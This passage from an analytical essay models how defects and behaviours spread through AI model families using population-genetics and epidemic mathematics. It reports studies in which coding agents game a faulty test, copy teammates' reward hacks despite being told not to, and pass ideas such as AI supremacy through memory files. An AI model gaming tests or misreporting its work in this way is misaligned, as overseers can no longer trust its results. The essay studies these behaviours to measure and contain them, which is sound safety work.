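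The derivatives still matter collectively. If training is equally likely to add a defect to each of the 111 models, defects that start in the base model account for only about 35% of the expected number of affected models, because the other 110 together have many more chances to acquire one. In a family where 1,000 models descend directly from the base, the base accounts for about half. Defects added by derivatives are scattered, so users can switch to a clean relative, whereas a defect in the base appears throughout the family at once.

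Correcting the base model also takes longer to help than the graph model implies. In the graph model, copies of the corrected base would gradually overwrite all its descendants, whereas an old derivative in a repository keeps the defect until somebody rebuilds or withdraws it.

### When a few parents have most of the children

Luck can also concentrate descent. Some marine animals release millions of eggs, nearly all of which die, so a few parents produce much of the next generation. Biologists call this sweepstakes reproduction. Bjarki Eldon and John Wakeley applied a model of it to Pacific oysters in 2006. *Genetic Draft and Quasi-Neutrality in Large Facultatively Sexual Populations* (2011) argues that hitchhiking on very successful genotypes can create a similar pattern.

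When families are only moderately unequal, a standard approximation for the effective population size, used in *Linked selection and the evolution of altruism in family‐structured populations*, is

Nₑ ≈ N/σ²

where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring and the average is one. If one model in 100 has 100 children and the others have none, σ² is 99, so 10,000 models drift like about 100.

Kimura's formula assumes that frequencies change in many small steps, so it fails when some models leave vastly more descendants than others, even with a smaller Nₑ. If one randomly chosen parent supplies 70% of every new generation, a behaviour carried by 1% of models has a 1% chance of jumping to about 70% in a single generation and a 99% chance of falling to about 0.3%. The average is still 1%, as in ordinary drift. *The equilibrium allele frequency distribution for a population with reproductive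 skew* (2013) describes a broader mathematical theory of drift that allows for such jumps.

*Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions* (2021) calculates what happens to an advantageous variant. Suppose the chance that a parent has more than k offspring falls in proportion to k^−α when k is large. If α is at least 2, Haldane's 2s rule still applies. If α is between 1 and 2, a single carrier's chance of fixation is instead roughly proportional to

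s^(1/(α − 1))

At α = 1.5 this is s², so halving the advantage cuts the chance to a quarter. A 10% advantage gives a chance of the order of 1%, compared with 18% from Kimura's formula. At α = 1 the chance is about 1/N^(1 − s). In a population of a million, a carrier with a 10% advantage has about a four in a million chance of taking over, compared with one in a million for a neutral carrier. Success depends mainly on belonging to one of the huge families, and a small advantage barely affects who founds them.

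*On the fixation probability of an advantageous allele in a population* (2023) cites models in which some parents leave far more offspring than others and the two types can coexist indefinitely, with neither taking over.

### The measured shape of public model families

Hugging Face lets developers record which model they started from, so researchers can reconstruct many of its family trees. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. One typical tree begins with IBM's Granite model and contains 147 models over five generations. The base model has 18 direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantisations, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. A defect in the base model could therefore reach the other 146 models, while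 a defect that first appeared in any of the 16 childless models would not be passed on.

Some trees are nearly 40 generations deep, but most are wide and shallow. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child. The parent was itself a recorded fine-tune in only 40,922 cases, and the grandparent was too in 10,965 of those. About 79% of recorded fine-tunes are therefore one step from the top of their tree, 16% are two steps away and 6% are further down. Long chains like those in the theory of drift are rare here. A harmful behaviour in a typical public fine-tune came either from the base model or from a single round of further training.

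The fine-tunes are also concentrated among a few parents. Of the 18 billion possible pairs of fine-tunes, about 120 million are siblings, so two fine-tunes picked at random share a parent about 0.66% of the time. The rate would be the same if 152 parents each had an equal number of fine-tunes, so by this measure the 191,072 fine-tunes have an effective population size of about 152. The number of sibling triplets implies that at least one parent has more than 4,800 recorded fine-tunes.

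The records are far from complete. Only about a tenth of the 1.86 million models have a recorded fine-tuning parent. Some of the rest are adapters, quantisations or merges, some have no parent, and others have one that nobody recorded. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) hired trained annotators to trace derivations because Hugging Face's metadata often misses them. Laufer and colleagues also treat different sizes of the same model as unrelated, so two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters count as separate founders even though the same developer released them in the same series.

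The repository has since grown to 2,669,509 public model repositories as of 28 February 2026 (*Learning From the Best*, 2026). Concentration among language models has also increased. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked derivatives of about 1,500 leading open models and found that the share of new fine-tunes and adaptations based on Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The share based on Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

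These shifts show a limit of the graph model, in which the arrows never change. Developers can't replace the root of an existing tree, but they can abandon the tree and start from another root. Selection against a defective base model therefore happens mainly when developers choose a base for new projects. Their preferences can change quickly, as they did when developers moved from Llama to Qwen, but nothing indicates that a safety defect prompted that move.

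Downloads are also concentrated, though less clearly dominated by one developer. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Concentration fell for several years, then began to rise again in 2025. They also describe a growing layer of intermediaries that repackage base models for easier use. Three of these groups account for over 22% of recent downloads. If one of them introduced an error, it could spread almost as widely as an error in a base model.

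### How few founders there may be

No one has measured how many independent founders the models on Hugging Face have. These figures allow a rough estimate, which depends on how a defect arises.

For a defect specific to one set of weights, the relevant number is the effective number of parents, about 152 among the fine-tunes recorded in 2025. The number of founders is probably lower, because about a fifth of those fine-tunes had a parent that was itself a fine-tune, and some of these parents share an ancestor.

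If a defect comes from data or training methods that a developer uses for all its models, those models together count as one founder. Of new language-model derivatives, 69% are based on Qwen and 11% on Llama, so two picked at random come from the same developer's models at least 49% of the time, about as often as if two developers had equal shares. A defect common to all Qwen models would be present in more than two thirds of new derivatives before drift or selection had any effect.

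A reasonable estimate is therefore two to 150 effective founders for a repository of about three million models. The true number could be higher if many models without a recorded parent were trained from scratch, or lower if most of them are unrecorded derivatives of the same popular models. There are certainly more actual founders, since Lambert and Brand alone track about 1,500 leading models, but most of those have few descendants.

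Even at the upper end of this range, with an effective size of 150, selection has little influence on behaviours that change a model's chance of becoming a parent by much less than 0.7%, so whether they spread depends mostly on luck. Most failures too rare to show up in testing have an even smaller effect on that chance.

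## Where software reproduction breaks the biological assumptions

The fixation formulas can be corrected for cases where student models bring back lost behaviours from their prior, developers set fitness deliberately, or a few parent models supply most of the children. Other features of software reproduction change what loss and fixation mean, because old models stay available, developers restore and merge them, working agents copy each other without any training, and one update can change thousands of deployments in a day.

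### Growing populations without deaths

In the Moran process every birth comes with a death, which is why a variant can disappear or take over. But public repositories rarely remove anything. Suppose a repository starts with 100 models, one of which gives dangerous advice, and every new model is a copy of an existing one picked at random. This process is called a Pólya urn. The dangerous advice can neither disappear nor reach fixation, because all 100 original models remain. Its share of the repository settles at a random level, which averages 1% and has about a 0.6% chance of exceeding 5%.

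Selection changes the share of models that carry the behaviour very slowly. If developers are 10% more likely to copy a given carrier than a given clean model, carriers eventually make up almost the whole repository. But the ratio of carriers to clean models rises only about tenfold each time the number of clean models grows ten-billion-fold, because every old model continues to attract copies. In practice, developers mostly build on recent models, which is how Qwen could displace Llama among new derivatives without anyone deleting a Llama model.

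Fixation therefore needs a definition based on current activity. One option is the share of new descendants that have the behaviour, so that it is fixed when every model made in the past month has it. Another is the share of use, which weights each model by the number of questions it answers. The two measures can differ. If every new model gives dangerous advice but most people still use an older one that doesn't, the behaviour is fixed by the first measure but uncommon by the second.

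Population growth also raises the chance that a rare behaviour survives. In a population that grows by a fraction g per generation, a carrier with advantage s has (1 + s)(1 + g) children on average instead of 1 + s. Otto and Whitlock (1997), in *The Probability of Fixation in Populations of Changing Size*, put this into Haldane's calculation and found that the chance of a single carrier's line surviving is about 2(s + g). With an advantage of 0.1% and growth of 1% per generation, the chance is 2.2%, compared with about 0.2% at constant size.

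Otto and Whitlock use "probability of fixation" to mean the chance of having descendants after a very long time. Growth in the number of models protects a behaviour from early loss without making it spread faster. A behaviour with a 0.1% advantage would still take about 9,200 generations to go from 1 in 10,000 models to half of them.

Even a behaviour at a disadvantage can persist if the population grows fast enough. With a 1% disadvantage and 5% growth, a single model with the behaviour has about a 7% chance of founding a line that survives indefinitely. If it does, the number of dangerous models rises even as their share of the population falls.

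A behaviour that developers are trying to select against is less likely to take over a family of models that is growing. Otto and Whitlock simulated populations that began with 100 members, one of which had a variant with a 1% disadvantage. The variant took over in 0.30% of runs when the population stayed the same size, 0.09% when it doubled after ten generations, and 0.57% when it halved. The behaviour is therefore more likely to take over a shrinking family of models.

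These calculations assume that growth does not depend on the behaviour. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* considers populations whose size depends on which variants they contain. The same could happen with models if a behaviour that users like, such as flattery, attracted more developers to the family that has it.

### Stored ancestors

Loss and fixation are permanent in the standard formulas, but a developer who keeps old checkpoints can reverse either.

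Suppose a lineage has a 5% chance of acquiring a defect in each generation, and its developer then has a 20% chance per generation of finding the defect and restoring a clean checkpoint. In the long run, the lineage has a defect 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20) = 20% of the time. Without restoration, it would eventually acquire a defect and keep it. With restoration, the relevant quantity is the share of time spent with the defect, as it was for learners whose prior could reintroduce a behaviour.

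The developer must keep checkpoints long enough to still have one from before the defect appeared. With the same 20% detection rate per generation, about half of all defects go unnoticed for three generations. If the developer stores only the three previous checkpoints, all of them have the defect by then.

Gilestro compares stored checkpoints to a seed bank, which lets a plant population breed with its own ancestors. In the experiment with three lineages of a small language model, some lineages merged in every generation with their own ancestor from three generations earlier, and others with a contemporary from another lineage. Final accuracy over six skills was 0.66 with the ancestor and 0.27 with the contemporary, and it was higher with the ancestor in every repetition. The ancestor lacked the lineage's newest skills but had learned nothing in a way that conflicted with the lineage.

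Lineages that never merged reached 0.80, so the result doesn't show that merging with an ancestor is better than leaving a model alone. The experiment also tested only useful skills. If the ancestor predates a harmful habit, an equal merge halves the weight change behind the habit, but also halves the changes behind everything useful the lineage has learned since that ancestor.

A developer who restores an old checkpoint to recover a lost skill also restores any harmful behaviour that later training had removed. A checkpoint helps only if developers still recognise it as the better version. In one of Gilestro's simulations, a population that adopted its own degraded output as its new standard never recovered what it had lost, no matter what real data it later received.

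### Children with several parents

In the standard formulas, each child has one parent and inherits its variant whole. Averaging the weights of several models works more like blending inheritance, the theory before Mendel that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that blending would halve a rare advantageous trait at every cross, so the trait would soon disappear. Mendel's discovery that genes pass on intact answered this objection for organisms, but the objection does apply to averaged weights.

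If only one of four models has a particular weight change, averaging the four leaves a quarter of that change. If the merged model is then averaged with a model without the change in each of five further generations, less than 1% of it remains. Selection has little time to favour the behaviour before it fades.

Experiments confirm that dilution can weaken what a model has learned. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied three agents trained by reinforcement learning, one for coding, one for using tools and one for handling long documents. The coding agent differed from the shared base model in only 3.2% of its weights. When the researchers shrank the changes unique to one agent to a third of their size, as averaging three models would, that agent's performance on its own tasks dropped sharply.

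One merging method averages the changes that several parent models share and keeps the others at full strength or increases them. This preserves specialised skills, but it would also preserve a harmful change that only one parent had, because the method doesn't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones.

The outcome differs when developers pool the parents' answers instead of their weights. Suppose one of ten teachers gives dangerous advice in 1 of 10,000 answers. A developer can train a student on answers from one randomly chosen teacher or on an equal mixture from all ten. The expected rate of dangerous advice in the training data is 1 in 100,000 either way, but the chance that the data contain any can differ greatly.

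| Training answers | One teacher at random | Mixture of ten teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 63% |

Gilestro proved that sampling from one model and sampling from a mixture of ten are equivalent when a behaviour is so rare that even its carrier would seldom contribute more than one example. The mixture is ten times as likely to include the carrier but contains a tenth as much of its output. With a larger sample, the mixture is more likely to preserve a skill that developers want to keep, and for the same reason is more likely to pass on a harmful habit at a low rate.

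Routing avoids dilution by keeping each specialist intact and sending every question to the one trained for it. On hard tasks with 7-billion-parameter models, Gilestro measured an accuracy of 0.50 with routing and 0.41 with averaged weights. Averaging did no better than the best single specialist. A union of parents has a similar effect in simulations, where the child produces each item as often as the parent that produces it most. Both methods would preserve a specialist's harmful habit at full strength on the questions that specialist receives, unless whoever chooses the specialist also tests for harm.

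Repeated averaging can also destroy abilities that every parent has. In Gilestro's study, lineages that had to merge with a contemporary in every generation did as well as unmerged ones for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Lineages that could reject merges finished at 0.79, and by the sixth generation they had rejected every proposed merge.

Part of the damage came from conflicting conventions. If one parent has learned to answer a two-choice question with "yes" or "no" and the other with "1" or "2", the merged model must go against at least one of them. The same is true if one parent refuses a dangerous request and the other complies. But conflict didn't explain when the collapse began. When Gilestro delayed the conflicting skills until the last two generations, accuracy still started to fall in the fourth generation.

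Neither a single rate of dilution nor a fixation formula can therefore predict what happens to a behaviour under repeated merging. The most practical alternative is to test the merged model against its parents before building on it. Comparing the parents' answers can also give some warning. Across 39 pairs of specialists, Gilestro found that the more often two parents disagreed, the more accuracy their merger tended to lose (a rank correlation of 0.45). The distance between the parents' weight changes had no detectable relationship with the loss.

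### Spread between contemporaries

AI agents that work together can adopt each other's behaviour without anyone training a new model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which code could pass only by cheating. Vaid told the agents not to cheat, but 7% of those working alone did. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

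Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission had a label. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so contact with a cheater doesn't always lead an agent to cheat.

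The behaviour spread through the agents' context, meaning the text they could see while working. The weights never changed and no model had any descendants, so a fixation model based on descent would miss this spread completely. Much of the effect disappeared when the context was removed. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%.

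Models of infectious disease fit these facts better because they allow one member to affect many contemporaries and later recover. In the model proposed by Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, an agent's session can be susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered, and a reset can make it susceptible again. If an infected agent passes its work to d others on average before it recovers, and each adopts the behaviour with probability q, the basic reproduction number is

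R₀ = dq

If each agent has five recipients, and each recipient has a 15% chance of adopting the behaviour, R₀ is 0.75 and an outbreak reaches four agents on average, including the first. With a 25% chance, R₀ is 1.25, and the behaviour can spread through a large population. The early stage is the same branching process Haldane used, with R₀ in place of 1 + s. If the number of new infections per agent follows a Poisson distribution and R₀ is 1.25, the first case has about a 37% chance of starting a large outbreak.

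A behaviour that spreads between agents like an infection can persist without reaching fixation. In the simplest epidemic model with recovery and reinfection, the infected share I changes at the rate βI(1 − I) − γI, where β is the transmission rate, γ is the recovery rate and R₀ = β/γ. When R₀ is 1.25, the share settles at 1 − 1/R₀, or 20%, and can stay there indefinitely as some agents recover and others catch the behaviour.

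Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derived a more specific threshold for agents that use earlier agents' passing code as examples. The share of cheats among passing submissions grows from a low level if

kθ₁/u₀ > 1

where k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ₁ is the chance that it cheats successfully when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u₀ is its success rate without any cheats in view. If k is 5 and θ₁ is 5%, cheating dies out when agents can solve 80% of the problems, because the value is about 0.3, but spreads when they can solve only 20%, because it is 1.25. Honest solutions dilute the cheats on easy problems and are scarce on hard ones.

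In experiments, cheats mostly faded across the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks they persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, one type of cheat became more common as the comments justifying it grew more persuasive. The behaviour changed as it spread, which a mathematical model with a constant adoption rate doesn't allow for.

Susceptibility also varied greatly between models and settings, so an R₀ measured for one model and task may not hold for another. Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied one type of cheat in up to 85% of cases, while GPT-5.5 almost never did so on its first attempt. In Vaid's study, several OpenAI models copied readily, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

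Simple epidemic models have had mixed success describing whole outbreaks. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted two of them to the spread of alarm in a simulated evacuation shelter. The spread didn't require a critical mass of alarmed agents, but neither model could reproduce both phases of the outbreak with one pair of transmission and recovery rates.

Some behaviours survive a reset because agents write them into files. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), agents spread ideas through messages and saved them in memory files that later sessions would read. The ideas ranged from whale welfare to AI supremacy over humans. Harmful ideas generally spread less well, though some models still adopted them.

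Behaviour that spreads between agents can also be inherited if a developer trains a new model on their transcripts. A model that cheats in 7% of cases when alone could produce transcripts in which 94% of submissions involve cheating, so the new model would start out cheating much more often than tests of its parent alone suggest. Vaid calls it an open problem whether this would cause lasting misalignment.

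### One decision that changes many models

In the standard models, carriers are copied or removed separately, so a population with many carriers is unlikely to lose them all at once. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change every deployment with one patch.

Suppose 100 deployments give dangerous advice. If 100 different operators each have a 1% chance per month of fixing theirs, about 55 will still give the advice after five years. If one company controls them all and has a 1% chance per month of issuing a patch, there is a 55% chance that all 100 will still give the advice after five years and a 45% chance that none will. The expected number is the same in both cases, but the actual number varies far more when one company is in control. For this purpose, the effective size of the population is the number of independent decisions, which is one when a single company controls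 every deployment.

A patch can also stop contagion without removing the behaviour from any model's weights. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a brief warning about self-propagating ideas to an agent's system prompt made the agent almost immune. A company could add such a warning to all its agents at once. In the earlier example with five recipients, reducing the chance of adoption from 25% to 10% would lower R₀ from 1.25 to 0.5, and outbreaks would die out.

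In Vaid's experiments, warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did when the record showed that it had already been accepted. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Rejecting cheats from the start did not stop the copying either. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. A recall may therefore need to delete the example as well as condemn it, though Vaid did not test this.

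Central control can spread a behaviour as quickly as it can remove one. Wu and colleagues note that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster. If a company sends a faulty update to 10,000 deployments, all of them can become carriers without the behaviour ever being rare. The chance of fixation is then the chance that the update is faulty and passes the company's tests. Recalls are less effective for open-weight models, because the original developer can't change copies that others have downloaded.

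### Which results survive

The formula for sampling loss still applies after all these changes. The chance that M sampled answers include no example of a behaviour with frequency p is (1 − p)^M, whether or not the population is growing or anyone keeps old checkpoints. But the loss is less likely to be permanent, because a checkpoint, a merge or another agent can bring the behaviour back.

Selection and contagion still need a first case of the behaviour, but it doesn't have to come from the model's ancestors. After being told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of Vaid's team agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Checking a model's ancestors is therefore not enough to rule out a behaviour.

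A consistently rewarded behaviour also still grows steadily, even in an expanding population, if each generation descends from the one before and developers measure the behaviour among new descendants. Growth stops being steady if the reward changes, developers apply a patch or merging dilutes the behaviour.

A neutral behaviour's 1/N chance of taking over, and the roughly 2N generations this takes, don't apply to an open ecosystem of models. Both figures assume that the population size is fixed and that a behaviour which has died out or taken over stays that way. They remain useful for a closed chain of training sets of constant size, where each set replaces the last. For a public repository, it is more useful to forecast the behaviour's share of new descendants over a stated period, and for a team of agents, to estimate whether each case of the behaviour leads to more than one new case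 on average.

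## Telling drift from selection in real model families

A behaviour can become more common from one model to the next through selection, through chance (drift), or because student models exaggerate what they learn. Even a smooth rise is weak evidence of selection. Ahern and colleagues simulated a variant under drift alone and grouped the results into time periods, as linguists do with old texts. The grouped data formed an S-shaped curve of the kind that linguists had often taken as evidence of selection.

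### Comparing a change with the size of drift

The simplest test compares the change in the behaviour's rate with the neutral variance, p(1 − p)/N. In the earlier example, with a starting rate of 1% and 30,000 training answers, the standard deviation was 0.06 percentage points. A rise to 1.5% would be nearly nine standard deviations, far more than sampling the answers could explain.

The test is only as reliable as the value used for N. If the developer picked the student for its coding score from candidates whose rates ranged from 0.5% to 1.5%, that choice could have produced the rise by chance, no matter how many answers each candidate trained on.

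People outside the company usually don't know N at all, and two measurements can't then separate drift from selection. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, showed that with frequencies x₀ and x₁ at times t₀ and t₁, the best fit is always an infinite population with no drift and a selection coefficient of

s = ln[x₁(1 − x₀)/(x₀(1 − x₁))]/(t₁ − t₀)

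For a rise from 1% to 1.5% in one generation, this gives s = 0.41, even if the whole rise was luck.

### The frequency increment test

With three or more measurements, the path itself contains information about N. The frequency increment test of Feder and colleagues divides each change by the amount of drift expected at that frequency:

Yᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)/√[2xᵢ₋₁(1 − xᵢ₋₁)(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁)]

Under drift, these values have a mean of zero and roughly equal variance. A t-test checks whether their mean is further from zero than their scatter would explain. N affects only the scatter, so the test can be run without knowing N.

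The table shows the test results for two invented lineages, in both of which the behaviour rises from 20% to 52% in four generations. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if only drift were acting.

| Lineage | Start | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20% | 28% | 35% | 44% | 52% | 0.0005 |
| Uneven | 20% | 45% | 30% | 38% | 52% | 0.38 |

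Drift could produce a 32-point rise in four generations only if N were small, and a small N would also make the changes between generations uneven. Drift therefore fits the uneven lineage but not the steady one.

A low p-value shows that something pushed the frequency in one direction, but not what it was. If each student model slightly exaggerated the behaviour, the frequency would rise as steadily as it would if the behaviour were rewarded.

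The test also often misses real selection. Feder and colleagues found that it works well when Ns is above about 10, but loses power when selection is so strong that the variant fixes before anyone has taken enough measurements. It is also unreliable when a variant's frequency is close to 0% or 100%, and rare harmful behaviours are close to 0%. Small samples weaken it further. In data from viruses evolving at high temperatures, with ten or fewer viruses sampled each time, only one mutation gave a significant result, although most of the mutations were probably beneficial.

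Linguists have also found that a test for selection can give different results depending on how the data are grouped into time periods. In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the 36 English verbs that Ahern and colleagues had studied, grouping the texts in 13 ways. Under most groupings, three to seven verbs still tested as under selection, but often not the same ones. Only four verbs, including "sneak" and "wake", showed selection under most groupings. The conclusion that drift could explain most of the changes held up better than the result for any particular verb.

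*Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023) presents a later method that works better for frequencies near 0% and 100%. It estimates s and N together and allows for the chance that a variant has disappeared or taken over between measurements. Using only word frequencies, it dated Spanish spelling reforms of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries with good accuracy. With enough measurements, a similar analysis might show when a developer introduced a reward.

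Comparable measurements are rarely available for model families. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, found few for language habits in the newest releases. They also point out that a model can change while its name stays the same. In September 2026, for instance, Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro three days after its release with a version that repeated itself less, and kept the same name. Anyone tracking repetition by model name would have mixed data from two models.

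### Replicates, control traits and removing the cause

Repeating the same step many times is more informative than following one lineage for longer. Feder and colleagues showed that even two time points are enough to tell drift from selection if several replicates start from the same place, because how much the replicates differ shows how strong drift is.

Suppose a behaviour becomes more common in all six of a developer's lineages. If each was equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of this is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. That looks like good evidence against drift, but it has three weaknesses:

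- The lineages may not be independent. If three of them learned from one teacher's answers and three from another's, there may be only two independent results, and the chance that both rise is 1 in 4.
- Somebody may have chosen the behaviour because it rose. Among 100 neutral habits, one or two would be expected to rise in all six lineages.
- A shared bias in how the students learn would raise all six without any reward.

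Successive releases from one company are even less independent, since each may inherit weights, data and graders from the last. Different companies' models can also move in opposite directions. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) measured how often answers on several topics opened with a safety disclaimer. The rate rose in Anthropic's Claude models, reaching 46% in Claude 4.5 Haiku, but fell to 0.2% in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. Drift in two separate lineages could produce this split, but so could different company policies.

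Early results can also be a poor guide to later ones. *Low concordance of short‐term and long‐term selection responses in experimental Drosophila populations* compared the gene variants that seemed to be under selection at generations 10 and 60 in ten replicate fly populations. Only 8% of the variants flagged at either generation were flagged at both.

Neutral control traits help when the strength of drift varies, as it does if a developer builds one generation from many parents and the next from one. Nishino (2013), in *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies*, divides the suspect trait's change by the typical change in R control traits over the same interval:

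t = Y₀/√[(Y₁² + Y₂² + … + Y_R²)/R]

N cancels out because it affects all the traits equally. If the suspect habit's scaled change is 0.30 and five controls change by 0.05, −0.10, 0.08, −0.04 and 0.12, then t is 3.6 and the p-value is about 0.016. The test works with a single interval, so it suits families with few releases. In Nishino's simulations, it detected selection more often than the original test when it had five or more controls.

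For language models, the controls could be choices between synonyms that don't affect any reward or filter. These choices would need to vary independently, which is hard to guarantee because one update to a network changes many behaviours at once.

The strongest test is to remove the suspected cause in some replicates and leave it in others. If a reward was responsible, the behaviour should stop spreading only in the replicates without the reward. The test also distinguishes the effect of the reward from that of a learning bias, which would continue after the reward was removed.

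### The goblins in OpenAI's models

The best-documented case of a spreading habit in commercial models is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% and use of "gremlin" rose 52%.

The rise alone is weak evidence of selection. It was measured between two points in time, and OpenAI checked those words because a safety researcher had already noticed them. People had proposed several other explanations before OpenAI published its own, and the rise was consistent with all of them. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes guesses that human raters loved goblins, or that the models were overusing one trick of vivid writing.

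The evidence for selection comes from a training reward that encouraged the style of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI compared the reward's scores for outputs on the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The outputs with these words scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. That percentage requires at least 21 datasets. If there were 21 and they were independent, the chance of a reward unrelated to these words favouring them in at least 16 would be less than 2%. This comparison is much better evidence of selection than the trait's rising frequency, because it directly measures the link between the trait and the reward.

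The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as common per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. This helped the investigators find the right part of the system, but it doesn't show selection by itself, because the personality's instructions also asked for playful language.

OpenAI also concluded that the habit had transferred to other contexts. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet during training creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Something else in the training could have raised both rates, so a matching training run without the Nerdy reward would have been a more direct test.

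The evidence for inheritance is that developers reused model outputs as training data. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training began before OpenAI had found the cause of the habit, so the old reward may have contributed along with the reused outputs.

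Mentions by GPT-5.4 fell after OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, but this was only a partial test. If the personality still accounted for two thirds of mentions, moving its users to the ordinary style would have cut the total by about 66% without any change to the model's weights. The fall therefore shows how much the prompt mattered, but it doesn't show that the model had lost the habit.

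OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the data, so even if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, we couldn't tell which change mattered more. For GPT-5.5 in the coding tool Codex, it added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction. Such a prompt can hide a habit without removing it, as with the owl preference studied by Vo and colleagues.

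The habit never came close to fixation among the models' outputs. Every copy of GPT-5.5 had the tendency, but most answers didn't mention goblins. The case shows that a reward can accidentally favour a rare habit and that the habit can outlast the feature it came from. We can't estimate from it how often this happens, because nobody would have investigated habits that died out.

### One-way changes on Hugging Face

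The family trees on Hugging Face contain far more parent-child pairs than any company's releases. Laufer and colleagues compared the traits that developers record for each model and found that the child's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of 320,065 pairs. They call these directed changes "drifts", although in genetics drift means random change.

Licence changes mostly went in one direction. The researchers ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84% of changes followed that order. For 132 of 140 pairs of licences, the more common direction of change agreed with the order. Random changes would also show some agreement with a best-fitting order, but nothing close to this much. Models tended to move from restrictive commercial licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, towards permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach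 of the original terms.

Other traits also changed in a consistent direction:

- Base models often listed many languages, while their descendants listed fewer, usually including English.
- Children's model cards, the documents that describe a model, were about half as long as their parents'.
- About 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

Siblings also resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, so they must have been changing in similar ways. If the changes were random and independent, each child would normally resemble its parent more than its siblings. For example, if each child had a 15% chance of changing its licence, it would match its parent 85% of the time, but two siblings would match at most 74.5% of the time.

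These results rule out undirected change, but they aren't evidence of selection. Laufer and colleagues measured how children differ from their parents (the transmission term of the Price equation), not which models have more children. To test for selection, researchers would need to compare how many children permissively and restrictively licensed models have, allowing for each model's age and quality.

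Convenience and labelling could explain much of the pattern. Automatically generated cards probably come from developers' fine-tuning software. A developer who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English text may list only English, even if the model still answers well in French. Laufer and colleagues also warn that changes to the website affect what developers report. The licence changes are harder to dismiss as labelling, because a licence is itself a label, but a developer could choose a permissive one out of preference, habit or ignorance of the parent's terms. Testing parent and child models in several languages would show whether their language abilities had changed along with their labels.

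### Traits that pass without any reward

A trait can also become more common in a new model even when training has not rewarded it and no visible examples remain. Engels and Nanda showed this inside one company in their work on hereditary traits in Gemini. A follow-up with open models tested whether negative emotional expression passes from teacher to student.

The teacher was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress when users keep telling it that it is wrong. The student was Qwen3.5-9B, a base model from a different family, trained on the teacher's answers to 20,000 varied prompts. Using another family largely rules out the hidden transfer that depends on shared starting weights. A judge model rated the most negative statement in each of the student's turns from 0 to 10.

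The student became more negative, though much less intensely than its teacher. Several controls narrowed down the explanation:

- Removing all 1,011 examples with any detectable negative emotion didn't prevent the transfer. A stricter filter removed 1,988 examples, but the student's average score fell only from 0.68 to 0.63.
- A student that learned from a Llama model's answers scored lower, so distillation in general was not the cause.
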